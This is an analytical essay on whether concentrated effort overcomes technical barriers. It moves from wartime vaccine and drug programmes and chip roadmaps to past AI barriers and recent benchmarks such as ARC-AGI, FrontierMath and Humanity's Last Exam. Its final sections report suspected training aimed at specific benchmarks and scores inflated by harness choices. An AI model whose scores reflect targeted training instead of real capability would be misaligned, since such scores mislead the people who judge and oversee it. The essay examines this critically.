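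D'Souza and colleagues use estimates by the economist Susan Athey and others to show why it helps to back different kinds of vaccine. Suppose a government backs the four vaccines with the best individual chances of working, 28.8% each. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of the four use the same technology, inactivated virus, and could all fail for the same reason, so the estimated chance is lower, at 63.1%. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raises the chance to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine has only a 21.6% chance on its own. Backing all 20 vaccines in the example raises it to 87.3%, with the last one adding just 0.2 percentage points.

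NASA made Apollo's most important choice, how to reach the Moon, by comparing several methods on paper and picking one in 1962. It didn't have to build them all, because engineers could calculate how much fuel each would need.

Pursuing one approach can also slow work on another. During the Second World War, American officials promoted growing penicillin from mould while also supporting research into synthesising it. Companies were reportedly slow to invest in factories for growing it because a synthetic version might have made the factories worthless.

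*A brief history of the global effort to develop a preventive HIV vaccine* (Esparza, 2013) describes three broad strategies, which researchers tried mostly in succession. They first tried to induce antibodies, then immune cells that attack infected cells, and later tried combinations and newer ideas. More money could have paid for more trials at once, but nobody had a candidate comparable to the leading Covid-19 vaccines.

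### How quickly could anyone tell whether it worked?

A bomb test gives a result in seconds. Covid-19 vaccine trials took only months because the virus was spreading so fast that many unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. HIV infections are much rarer, so HIV vaccine trials need thousands of people and several years. 张 (2026) writes in *攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光* that for a long time researchers didn't know which immune response would protect people and had to run large trials to find out. Lenacapavir, an effective preventive drug injected twice a year, creates a new difficulty, because a trial will reveal less about the vaccine if many volunteers use the drug.

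Progress can be slow even when tests are fast, because the time between attempts depends on the slowest step. In fusion, that step is construction. Researchers can measure the energy from an experiment immediately, but a larger machine may take ten years or more to build.

### Does money work once the science is known?

People often conclude from this history that money brings quick success when the science is known and only engineering remains. To test this idea, we can call a problem engineering if at least one known method should work and the doubts are about scale, cost or reliability. The science is missing if nobody knows a method that should work, even at enormous cost.

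The best evidence comes from pairs of wartime projects under similar pressure. An American commission developed a flu vaccine in less than two years during the Second World War, using knowledge scientists had accumulated since the 1930s. Crash programmes for vaccines against anthrax and other less familiar diseases failed, which D'Souza and colleagues attribute to weaker underlying science.

Penicillin is an even closer comparison, because two projects sought the same drug, one by growing mould and the other by chemical synthesis. The growers already had a mould that made penicillin and needed to increase the yield. Output rose from about 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, that was enough to treat 40 patients a month at first and 650,000 by the end. The chemists first had to work out penicillin's structure. Some of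 them promised results in months, but their programme closed without a practical method, and a complete synthesis took until 1957. In the terms used for AI, growing penicillin in bulk had bypassed the barrier to synthesising it.

The malaria programme had a similar outcome. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds and found an excellent drug, chloroquine, too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug on sale before the war, once researchers established that it was safe and effective.

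These cases support the inference, but the division between science and engineering is less clear than it looks in hindsight. When Roosevelt told his science adviser to proceed with the bomb in October 1941, nobody had produced a chain reaction. Scientists had good reason to expect one, and the programme spent little until they had more evidence. Fusion is hard to classify. Physicists have understood the basic reaction since the 1930s and produced it in a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but the behaviour of the hot, electrically charged gas in a reactor has repeatedly surprised them.

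The inference also says little about how long engineering takes. A problem can have a known method and still need decades of work.

### Bottlenecks in industry

Bottlenecks can attract effort without a government crash programme. In a 1969 essay, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why inventors work on one problem rather than another. Companies want to reduce all their costs, so the wish to save money gives inventors little direction. An obvious bottleneck gives them much more, and Rosenberg called such bottlenecks "focusing devices". Around 1900, for example, a new kind of steel allowed cutting tools to run much faster. Existing machines weren't strong enough for the higher speeds, so manufacturers redesigned the machines' frames and gears.

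Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, the "reverse salient", in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. The term originally described a section of an advancing military front that has fallen behind. Hughes used it for a lagging part of a technical system, which engineers turn into defined problems they can work on. For example, Thomas Edison's direct-current system could supply customers economically only within a short distance of a power station. Engineers improved the system somewhat, but the lasting solution was a rival system, alternating current, which carried electricity at high voltage over long distances. Both ideas help to explain why a recognised barrier attracts effort, but neither implies that the effort will succeed quickly.

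The semiconductor industry was unusually explicit about the barriers it faced. From the early 1990s, American companies published roadmaps of what chips and manufacturing equipment would have to achieve over roughly the next 15 years, and the project later became international. The roadmaps marked in red the requirements for which nobody knew a manufacturable solution, and gave a date for each.

Results varied widely. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with 180-nanometre features for 2001 and 130-nanometre ones for 2004, and companies produced them in about 1999 and 2001. The thin insulating layer inside transistors had begun to leak too much current, and a replacement reached the market in 2007, around two years after the date set in the roadmaps. Better insulation between a chip's wires arrived much later than planned. The 2001 edition forecast processor speeds of nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016,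 but speeds levelled off at around 4 gigahertz because faster chips got too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Calculating a fair success rate would require counting all the red entries, not just well-known examples.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography was one of the most delayed programmes. Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Japanese researchers demonstrated the extreme-ultraviolet version in the mid-1980s, and Intel and other companies began funding a large American programme in 1997. Around 2000, supporters expected chipmakers to be using it within about five to seven years, but Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC began large-scale production with it in 2018 and 2019, on machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

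The method had worked in the laboratory, so by the earlier definition the remaining problem was engineering. But air and glass absorb extreme-ultraviolet light, so the machines needed a vacuum and extremely precise mirrors. For years the light source was also too weak to print chips at an economical speed. Meanwhile, chipmakers printed finer features with the older light by putting water between the lens and the silicon and by printing some layers in several passes. They had a strong commercial reason to overcome the barrier and spent billions of dollars on it, but overcoming it still took more than 30 years from the first demonstration.

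### Could anyone have told beforehand?

NASA and the US Defense Department rate technologies from 1, for basic research, to 9, for equipment in use. D'Souza and colleagues argue that crash programmes suit technologies in the middle of the scale, and suggest that mRNA vaccines were at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. However, they take this rating from a 2021 government report, written after trials had shown that the vaccines worked. Before the trials, some scientists doubted that mRNA would ever be practical.

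Forecasts from the time are better evidence. In late June 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts, with a median of 25 years' experience, when they expected three milestones (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Kish (2020) gives the average answers in *McGill-CMU Study*. The experts' best guess was that a vaccine would be available to people at the highest risk in March or April 2021, and their soonest plausible date was February. Vaccination began in December 2020, earlier than even their soonest date. Their soonest date for results from a field study with at least 5,000 people was December 2020, and Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November.

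A larger group, of more than 1,000 virus researchers, made a better forecast in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, according to *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*. The paper described this as very optimistic, since even the accelerated Ebola vaccine had taken five years. Past vaccine development was a poor guide here because most earlier programmes had less money, urgency and preparation.

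With HIV, experts were at first too optimistic and then became more cautious. According to BioWorld, the biologist David Baltimore said in 2008 that a vaccine had been at least ten years away for the past 20 years. In 2012 Gary Nabel, who led vaccine research at a US government institute, again put it at least ten years away. By then there was a good biological reason for caution, because people almost never clear HIV. Most people recover from Covid-19, by contrast, which was early evidence that an immune system could defeat that virus. Heckler couldn't have known in 1984 how rarely people clear HIV, because scientists had only just identified it.

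Cancer researchers disagreed about this kind of evidence before the 1971 law. Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, thought a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning it had put into Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Because eminent scientists disagreed, a forecaster couldn't have settled the question by asking one of them for an opinion. She could have asked both men to name a drug that cured one of the common cancers, such as lung or bowel cancer, after it had spread, and neither could have done so.

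## How did earlier barriers in AI fall?

Five well-known examples of recognised barriers in AI that later fell are training networks with several layers, vanishing gradients, the board game Go, predicting the shapes of proteins, and puzzles about pronouns. As with the famous crash programmes, we can't calculate a success rate from these cases, but they show how long researchers waited for a solution, how much effort they made, and whether the people who succeeded were trying to overcome that barrier.

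### Networks with more than one layer

The earliest neural networks, called perceptrons, had a single layer of adjustable weights. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network can't learn some very simple rules, such as "exclusive or", which outputs yes only if exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding a hidden layer between input and output lets a network learn the rule, but training it then requires working out how much each hidden weight contributed to an error. Minsky and Papert also guessed, wrongly, that multi-layer networks would have similar limits, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018).

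Backpropagation solves the training problem. It works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known demonstration in 1986, but the mathematics was much older. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces the efficient version to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, who didn't apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed doing so in his 1974 dissertation. Hinton confirmed in a 2018 interview that many people had invented the method before him, as *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) notes.

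The key mathematics therefore existed about a year after Minsky and Papert described the barrier, but few people were looking for it. The usual explanation is that their book had driven researchers away. Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that work on perceptrons had already slowed for lack of new results, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Either way, interest was very low when Werbos was writing, and *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) gives this as the reason his work attracted so little attention. Because so little effort went into the problem, the 17-year wait is weak evidence that it was hard.

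### Gradients that shrink to nothing

Backpropagation had a weakness that Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed in his 1991 diploma thesis. The gradient is the set of numbers telling the training algorithm how to change each weight. As backpropagation moves back through the network, it multiplies the gradient by a new factor at each layer. Many networks of the time passed signals through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. If the weights are all 1, the most that can remain of the gradient is:

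- after 5 layers, 0.25⁵, or about one thousandth
- after 10 layers, 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth
- after 20 layers, 0.25²⁰, or about one trillionth

When the gradient shrinks at each layer, the layers furthest from the output barely learn. Large weights can instead make the gradient grow. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, it is more than 3,000 times larger after 20 layers.

The problem was especially bad in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, because each step acts like another layer. With very little money, Hochreiter, who had identified the barrier, and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed a targeted solution called long short-term memory (LSTM), which they published in 1997. An LSTM has memory cells that carry information from one step to the next with a factor of exactly 1, and small learned "gates" that control what enters and leaves. Because repeatedly multiplying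 by 1 doesn't shrink the gradient, it can persist over hundreds of steps.

Ordinary networks with many layers took longer. Researchers gradually found better starting weights, replaced the sigmoid with functions that have a slope of 1 for positive inputs, and learned to rescale the signals between layers. In December 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks and trained one with 152 layers. Each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the gradient has a direct path back. The team was trying to explain why an ordinary 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the data used to train it. The team thought earlier methods had largely dealt with vanishing gradients, though people often describe residual networks as the cure.

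### Go

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *New Scientist* in 1965 that programming a computer to play Go well would be even harder than programming one to play chess well. Programmers would have to express vague principles of good play precisely or build a program that learned. Most programmers first tried to write down the principles. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) explains that a chess program looks several moves ahead and uses a formula to estimate who is winning, but nobody could find a good formula for Go. Go also has far more positions. After one move by each player, there are 400 in chess and more than 130,000 in Go (Thompson, Ge and Manso, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, 2022). The same paper quotes the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people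 at Go.

A program can avoid the formula by finishing the game many times with random moves and choosing the move that wins most often. Bernd Brügmann tried this in 1993. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), other researchers treated it as a curiosity, and little happened for ten years. Two researchers returned to the idea in 2003, and in 2006 Rémi Coulom added a tree search that concentrates the random games on the most promising moves.

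Google's DeepMind began working on Go in about 2014. Its program, AlphaGo, combined tree search with one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated who was winning, and the team improved the program through reinforcement learning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out that researchers had tried some of the same methods in the 1990s, but that nobody had used them at close to AlphaGo's scale.

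Before then, most Go programs had come from individuals, pairs of programmers or university teams. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that they had still improved by about one stone a year for three decades (a stone is an extra move given to the weaker player at the start). In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a former champion, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone head start. Extending Grace's trend from that game would have put the best programs level with top professionals in about 2017 or 2018. That forecast would have been wrong by a year or two, compared with at least eight decades for Hut's.

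### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a 1973 paper, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, which implied that someone could in principle predict the shape from the sequence. Predicting protein shapes became an important test of machine learning, although it is a problem in biology rather than a missing ability of AI.

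Since 1994 researchers have measured their progress in predicting the shapes of proteins through a contest called CASP, held every two years. Entrants cannot know the answers in advance, because laboratories have only just worked out the proteins' shapes or are still studying them. More than 100 groups take part, and some suspend their other research for months. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. The best team's median score on the hardest proteins was below about 45 in every round from 2006 to 2014, and was still around 40 in 2016. DeepMind, which began work on the problem that year, scored 58.9 with AlphaFold in 2018 and 87.0 with a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020.

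AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on knowledge about proteins. It compared each protein with related ones from other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close in the folded shape. The network also kept estimates for every pair of amino acids and adjusted them in groups of three, since the distances between three points must be able to form a triangle. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of most single proteins well, but it doesn't simulate how they fold.

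### Pronoun puzzles

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" means the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011 and named it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after the computer scientist who had published an early example in 1972. People get about 95% right, and random guessing gets 50%. Levesque thought a program would need common sense to do well.

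*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that only six systems entered the challenge's one competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of similar questions. Most entrants had programmed in the particular facts needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones. In May 2019 a language model with some extra training on pronoun problems scored 72.5% on the main set of puzzles, and in November another reached 90.1%.

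Those models relied mainly on pretraining, which developers had introduced for language in general. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned in 2011 that clever engineers would find a way to solve the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right. Later researchers found that some puzzles contained accidental clues and that scores fell considerably under stricter conditions. Models had beaten the test by 2022, but Kocijan and colleagues still considered common sense a major unsolved problem.

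### Targeted solution or bypass?

| Barrier | Named in print | Effort that followed | What worked | Years | Aimed at the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training multi-layer networks | Minsky and Papert, 1969 | A few scattered researchers | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 | Yes, with older mathematics |
| Vanishing gradients in recurrent networks | Hochreiter, 1991 | A few academics | LSTM, 1997 | 6 | Yes |
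| Vanishing gradients in very deep networks | Hochreiter, 1991 | Little at first, many groups after about 2006 | Several methods, then residual networks, 2015 | 24 | Mostly, though residual networks had a neighbouring target |
| Go | Good, 1965 | Small teams, then DeepMind from about 2014 | AlphaGo, 2016 | 51 | Yes, with fairly general methods |
| Protein structure prediction | Anfinsen, 1973 | Over 100 groups, and DeepMind from 2016 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 47 | Yes |
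| Pronoun puzzles | Levesque, 2011 | A few specialist teams | Pretrained language models, 2019 | 8 | Only the extra training |

The pronoun puzzles are the only fairly clear bypass. This is some evidence against the view that progress comes almost entirely from scale rather than targeted ideas. But the set is small, and it probably contains too few bypasses, because people are more likely to write about barriers that somebody overcame than about those that gradually stopped mattering.

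The waits range from six to 51 years when counted from the first description of the barrier. They are much shorter when counted from the arrival of a well-funded team, at about two years for Go and four for protein structures. Those two cases are the best evidence in the set that focused effort works quickly, but DeepMind could choose its problems. By 2014 tree search had already made Go programs strong, and other laboratories had shown what large neural networks could do with images. A company that picks problems when they look solvable will succeed quickly more often than one that has to work on whatever is holding back the field.

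### Two programmes that missed

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that could reason, understand ordinary language and hold large stores of expert knowledge. The researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows, and designed machines with many processors to do this quickly. The project and its follow-up cost a little under ¥57 billion, or roughly $400 million. They produced working parallel computers and advances in logic programming, but the machines failed commercially. Ordinary computers were improving fast, and quicker deduction didn't help much when nobody knew how to supply the knowledge the machines were meant to reason about.

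The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its managers hoped to produce machine intelligence within ten years by developing chips, computer designs and AI software together. They also aimed to build a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. By 1985 the initiative was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions. A new head of the office responsible for it thought the approach had little promise and cut the AI funding sharply in 1987. The programme helped advance parallel computing and some planning software, but it didn't come close to machine intelligence.

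The two programmes spent far more than the inventors of backpropagation or LSTM, but they had much larger goals, so comparing costs is weak evidence of how much money helps. They are better evidence about choosing a target. Both assumed that useful intelligence would come mainly from rules, hand-entered knowledge and faster machines to process them. Like vaccines based on a single technology, these approaches were likely to fail together. A defender of crash programmes could answer that the American one was small. Its budget was about $1.8 billion in 2008 dollars, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost.

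### Falling returns in the Netflix Prize

The effect of focused effort is easier to see when there is one target and a public score. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million customer ratings. It offered $1 million for predicting further ratings with at least 10% less error than its own software. More than 50,000 people took part, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012).

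The leaders had reduced the error by 8.43% after one year. The second year added 1.01 percentage points and the rest of the contest added 0.65, for a total of 10.09% when it ended in July 2009. Early on, a lone contestant using the name Simon Funk had cut the error by about 6.3% with a simple method, which he made public. The 2007 winners combined 107 sets of predictions. They wrote in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) that each step was harder than the last, presumably because they had already used most of the clues in the data.

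Progress slowed partly because people rate films inconsistently, so even a perfect method would make errors. Feuerverger and colleagues thought the 10% target was close to the best anyone could do with this data. Progress can also stall and then speed up when someone finds a better approach. In protein prediction, the top score on the hardest proteins hardly rose for ten years, then gained about 47 points in four. Falling returns may therefore mean that researchers are near the limit of what is possible, or only of what their present method can do.

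### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods have done better than targeted ones over AI's history. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computing overtakes it. He considered search and learning the two most important such methods, and blamed the pattern on researchers who plan as though their computing power will stay the same.

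Sutton's examples include chess, in which deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding. Another is speech recognition, in which statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Later results in Go also support him. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, but in 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A closely related program then mastered chess.

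LSTM and AlphaFold 2 are counterexamples to Sutton's view, because both depended on careful design for a particular problem. LSTM is the weaker counterexample, because its memory cells contain no knowledge about language or speech and made it possible to train recurrent networks on many kinds of sequence. Sutton could reasonably count it as an improvement to a general method. AlphaFold 2 is harder for him to explain, because its designers built in facts about evolution and geometry, and it did far better than the less specialised networks other teams used. DeepMind left some of the built-in geometry out of AlphaFold 3 in 2024, so Sutton may turn out to be right in the long run.

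Sutton's claim is about decades, however, and he accepts that specialised knowledge usually helps in the short term. Someone asking whether a barrier will fall within three years could therefore accept the bitter lesson and still expect a targeted solution to arrive before a general one. The lesson is more useful for judging whether the targeted solution will last. For example, LSTM was a leading method for speech recognition and translation in the mid-2010s, but transformers then replaced it for most language tasks.

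### Waiting for ideas or for computing?

Barriers can last because nobody has the right idea or because the right idea needs more computing power than is available. To separate these causes, we can ask whether someone with today's knowledge could have overcome the barrier on the computers of the time. For "exclusive or", they clearly could have, because a network with a few hidden units can learn the rule and a computer from 1970 could have trained it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's small test problems would also have been manageable in 1991. Both barriers lasted because people lacked the right idea or had not noticed one that already existed.

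Large neural networks were impractical until computers became fast enough to train them. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made neural networks popular again in 2012, took five or six days to train on two graphics chips. Each chip could do roughly 800 times as many calculations per second as the Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985. Training AlexNet on a Cray-2 would therefore have taken about 25 years, even if the machine had enough memory. The Strategic Computing Initiative could not have built such a network in its first years, however good its researchers' ideas were.

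Go needed both more computing power and new ideas. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much processing power as the 1997 chess computer, with roughly 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times as powerful. This suggests how money can shorten a wait for computing, though it can't shorten the search for an idea as predictably. If the price of computing halves every two years, a project that buys 75 times as much computing as usual can do what an ordinary project would have to wait about 12 years to afford.

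Estimates of how much progress came from computing power differ. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the strength of chess programs, and between 49% and 94% across the five fields they studied. Grace attributed only about half the progress in chess and Go to hardware. Computers and software improved over the same years, so their effects are easily confused in a statistical comparison. Thompson and colleagues also report that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at world-champion level. The machine that reached that level in 1997 used vastly more computing power, most of which better ideas could have replaced if anyone had had them.

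Progress in protein prediction probably owed less to computing. Thompson and colleagues associate a tenfold increase in computing with a gain of 6.7 points in the protein score. At that rate, raising the top score from 40 to 87 would take about ten million times as much computing, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips. AlphaFold 2 also relied on training data from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment since the 1970s. Only a few thousand were available when CASP began in 1994, so even a team with AlphaFold 2's design and computers would have had very little to train it on.

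## How fast are tests of AI weaknesses solved, and does the weakness go too?

Researchers now often point out a weakness in AI by building a benchmark that the best systems fail. The benchmark gives the barrier a starting date and a public score, which most older barriers lacked. The ARC-AGI series is especially useful for judging how fast such barriers are overcome, because its creators said in advance what weakness they meant to expose, offered prizes for overcoming it, and twice built a harder version when scores rose.

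### ARC-AGI-1: five years

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it enough practice and data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in his test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, such as filling in every closed shape. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old ones helps little. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a later contest.

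AI systems did badly on these puzzles for years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024, although language models had become much better at other tasks.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prize money. The best score at the time was about a third. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest, reported a score of 39% ten days after the launch and one above 40% in July. The winning team reached 53.5% by the November deadline.

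A few weeks after that, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), puts the cost at $200 per puzzle for the lower score and over $1,000 for the higher one. Eleven months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a puzzle, about 400 times less than o3's lower-scoring run. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, which is level with the two human testers.

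### ARC-AGI-2: sixteen months

ARC Prize released a second version of its test in March 2025. The format was the same, but many of the new puzzles combined several rules or had a rule that depended on context. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people solved. AI scores were much lower than on the first version. OpenAI's publicly released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the first set of puzzles and 3.0% on the second.

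The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the best score was 24%. Contestants had to keep within tight limits on computing, but commercial systems did not. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025), and the company Poetiq had reached 54% by running a Google model in a "refinement loop", in which the model proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and the top score in OpenAI's own table that September was 95.0%.

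Some contest entries also showed how much of the test a system could pass without being generally intelligent. One prize-winning network had about seven million weights, far fewer than a commercial language model, and could only solve grid puzzles. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Another, with no pretraining, scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Both did much better on that version than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o could also write essays and computer code.

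### ARC-AGI-3: six months, and two scores for one model

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. At each step the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch in March 2026. A system scores 100% only if it completes every level in about as few actions as the median person who completed that level. The 2026 ARC Prize contests offered $2 million in prize money, according to The Decoder.

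The best AI system scored about 0.5% at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All these scores come from games ARC Prize doesn't publish, though it has to send the games to the companies' computers to test their models.

Astra also has a second score, 99.9%, from the same games with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees at each step, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. In Astra's case, these keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense older material when the record gets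 too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

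The argument over harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. With similar memory features, the model scored 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the published games, on which Sol scored 13.3% even in the official test. In reply, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can switch on.

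Astra's score with the Standard harness is the better guide to how much models improved between March and September, since that harness holds the surrounding software fixed. Its score with the Provider Adapter is arguably a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would still need more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but that prediction held for less than six months.

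ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real work has neither. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the September figures on 28 October.

### Research mathematics and expert questions

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, it had 50 research-level problems written by mathematicians, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

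Those two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Correcting a wrong answer can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't improved, but this can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same 42% error rate, a perfect system would still have scored at least 58% on the original problems, not 5%.

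Humanity's Last Exam has remained unsolved for longer. Released in early 2025, it contains 2,500 specialist questions on subjects from anatomy to ancient languages. The best score on the questions without images rose from 13.4% that year to 61.4% in 2026. Many of the questions depend on an obscure fact that a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned it. Some of the official answers are also wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research, and the exam's organisers later put the figure at about 18%. Gains may therefore slow while models still have more to learn.

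### Was anyone aiming at the test?

A rising score supports the claim about focused effort only if somebody was working on that weakness. AI companies seldom publish what they train on, so most of the evidence of such work is indirect.

| Test | Rise in the best score | Period | Known effort aimed at the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% to 87.5% | 2020 to December 2024 | Prizes, and OpenAI trained the o3 preview on most of the published practice puzzles |
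| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 95.0% | May 2025 to September 2026 | Prizes and purpose-built refinement loops |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | About 0.5% to 62.7% | March to September 2026 | Prizes, and possibly training on similar games |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 to September 2026 | OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to many of them |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4% to 61.4% | Early 2025 to 2026 | Little on record |

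Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it is to tell whether a higher score means a weakness has gone. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic had developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

One way to check whether the weakness has gone is to give the model a similar test that its developer couldn't have aimed at. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5's gain over Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it only tied with two other models. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks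 this pattern fits training on this kind of puzzle game. The evidence is suggestive, but Witness is one person's benchmark and can't show what Anthropic did.

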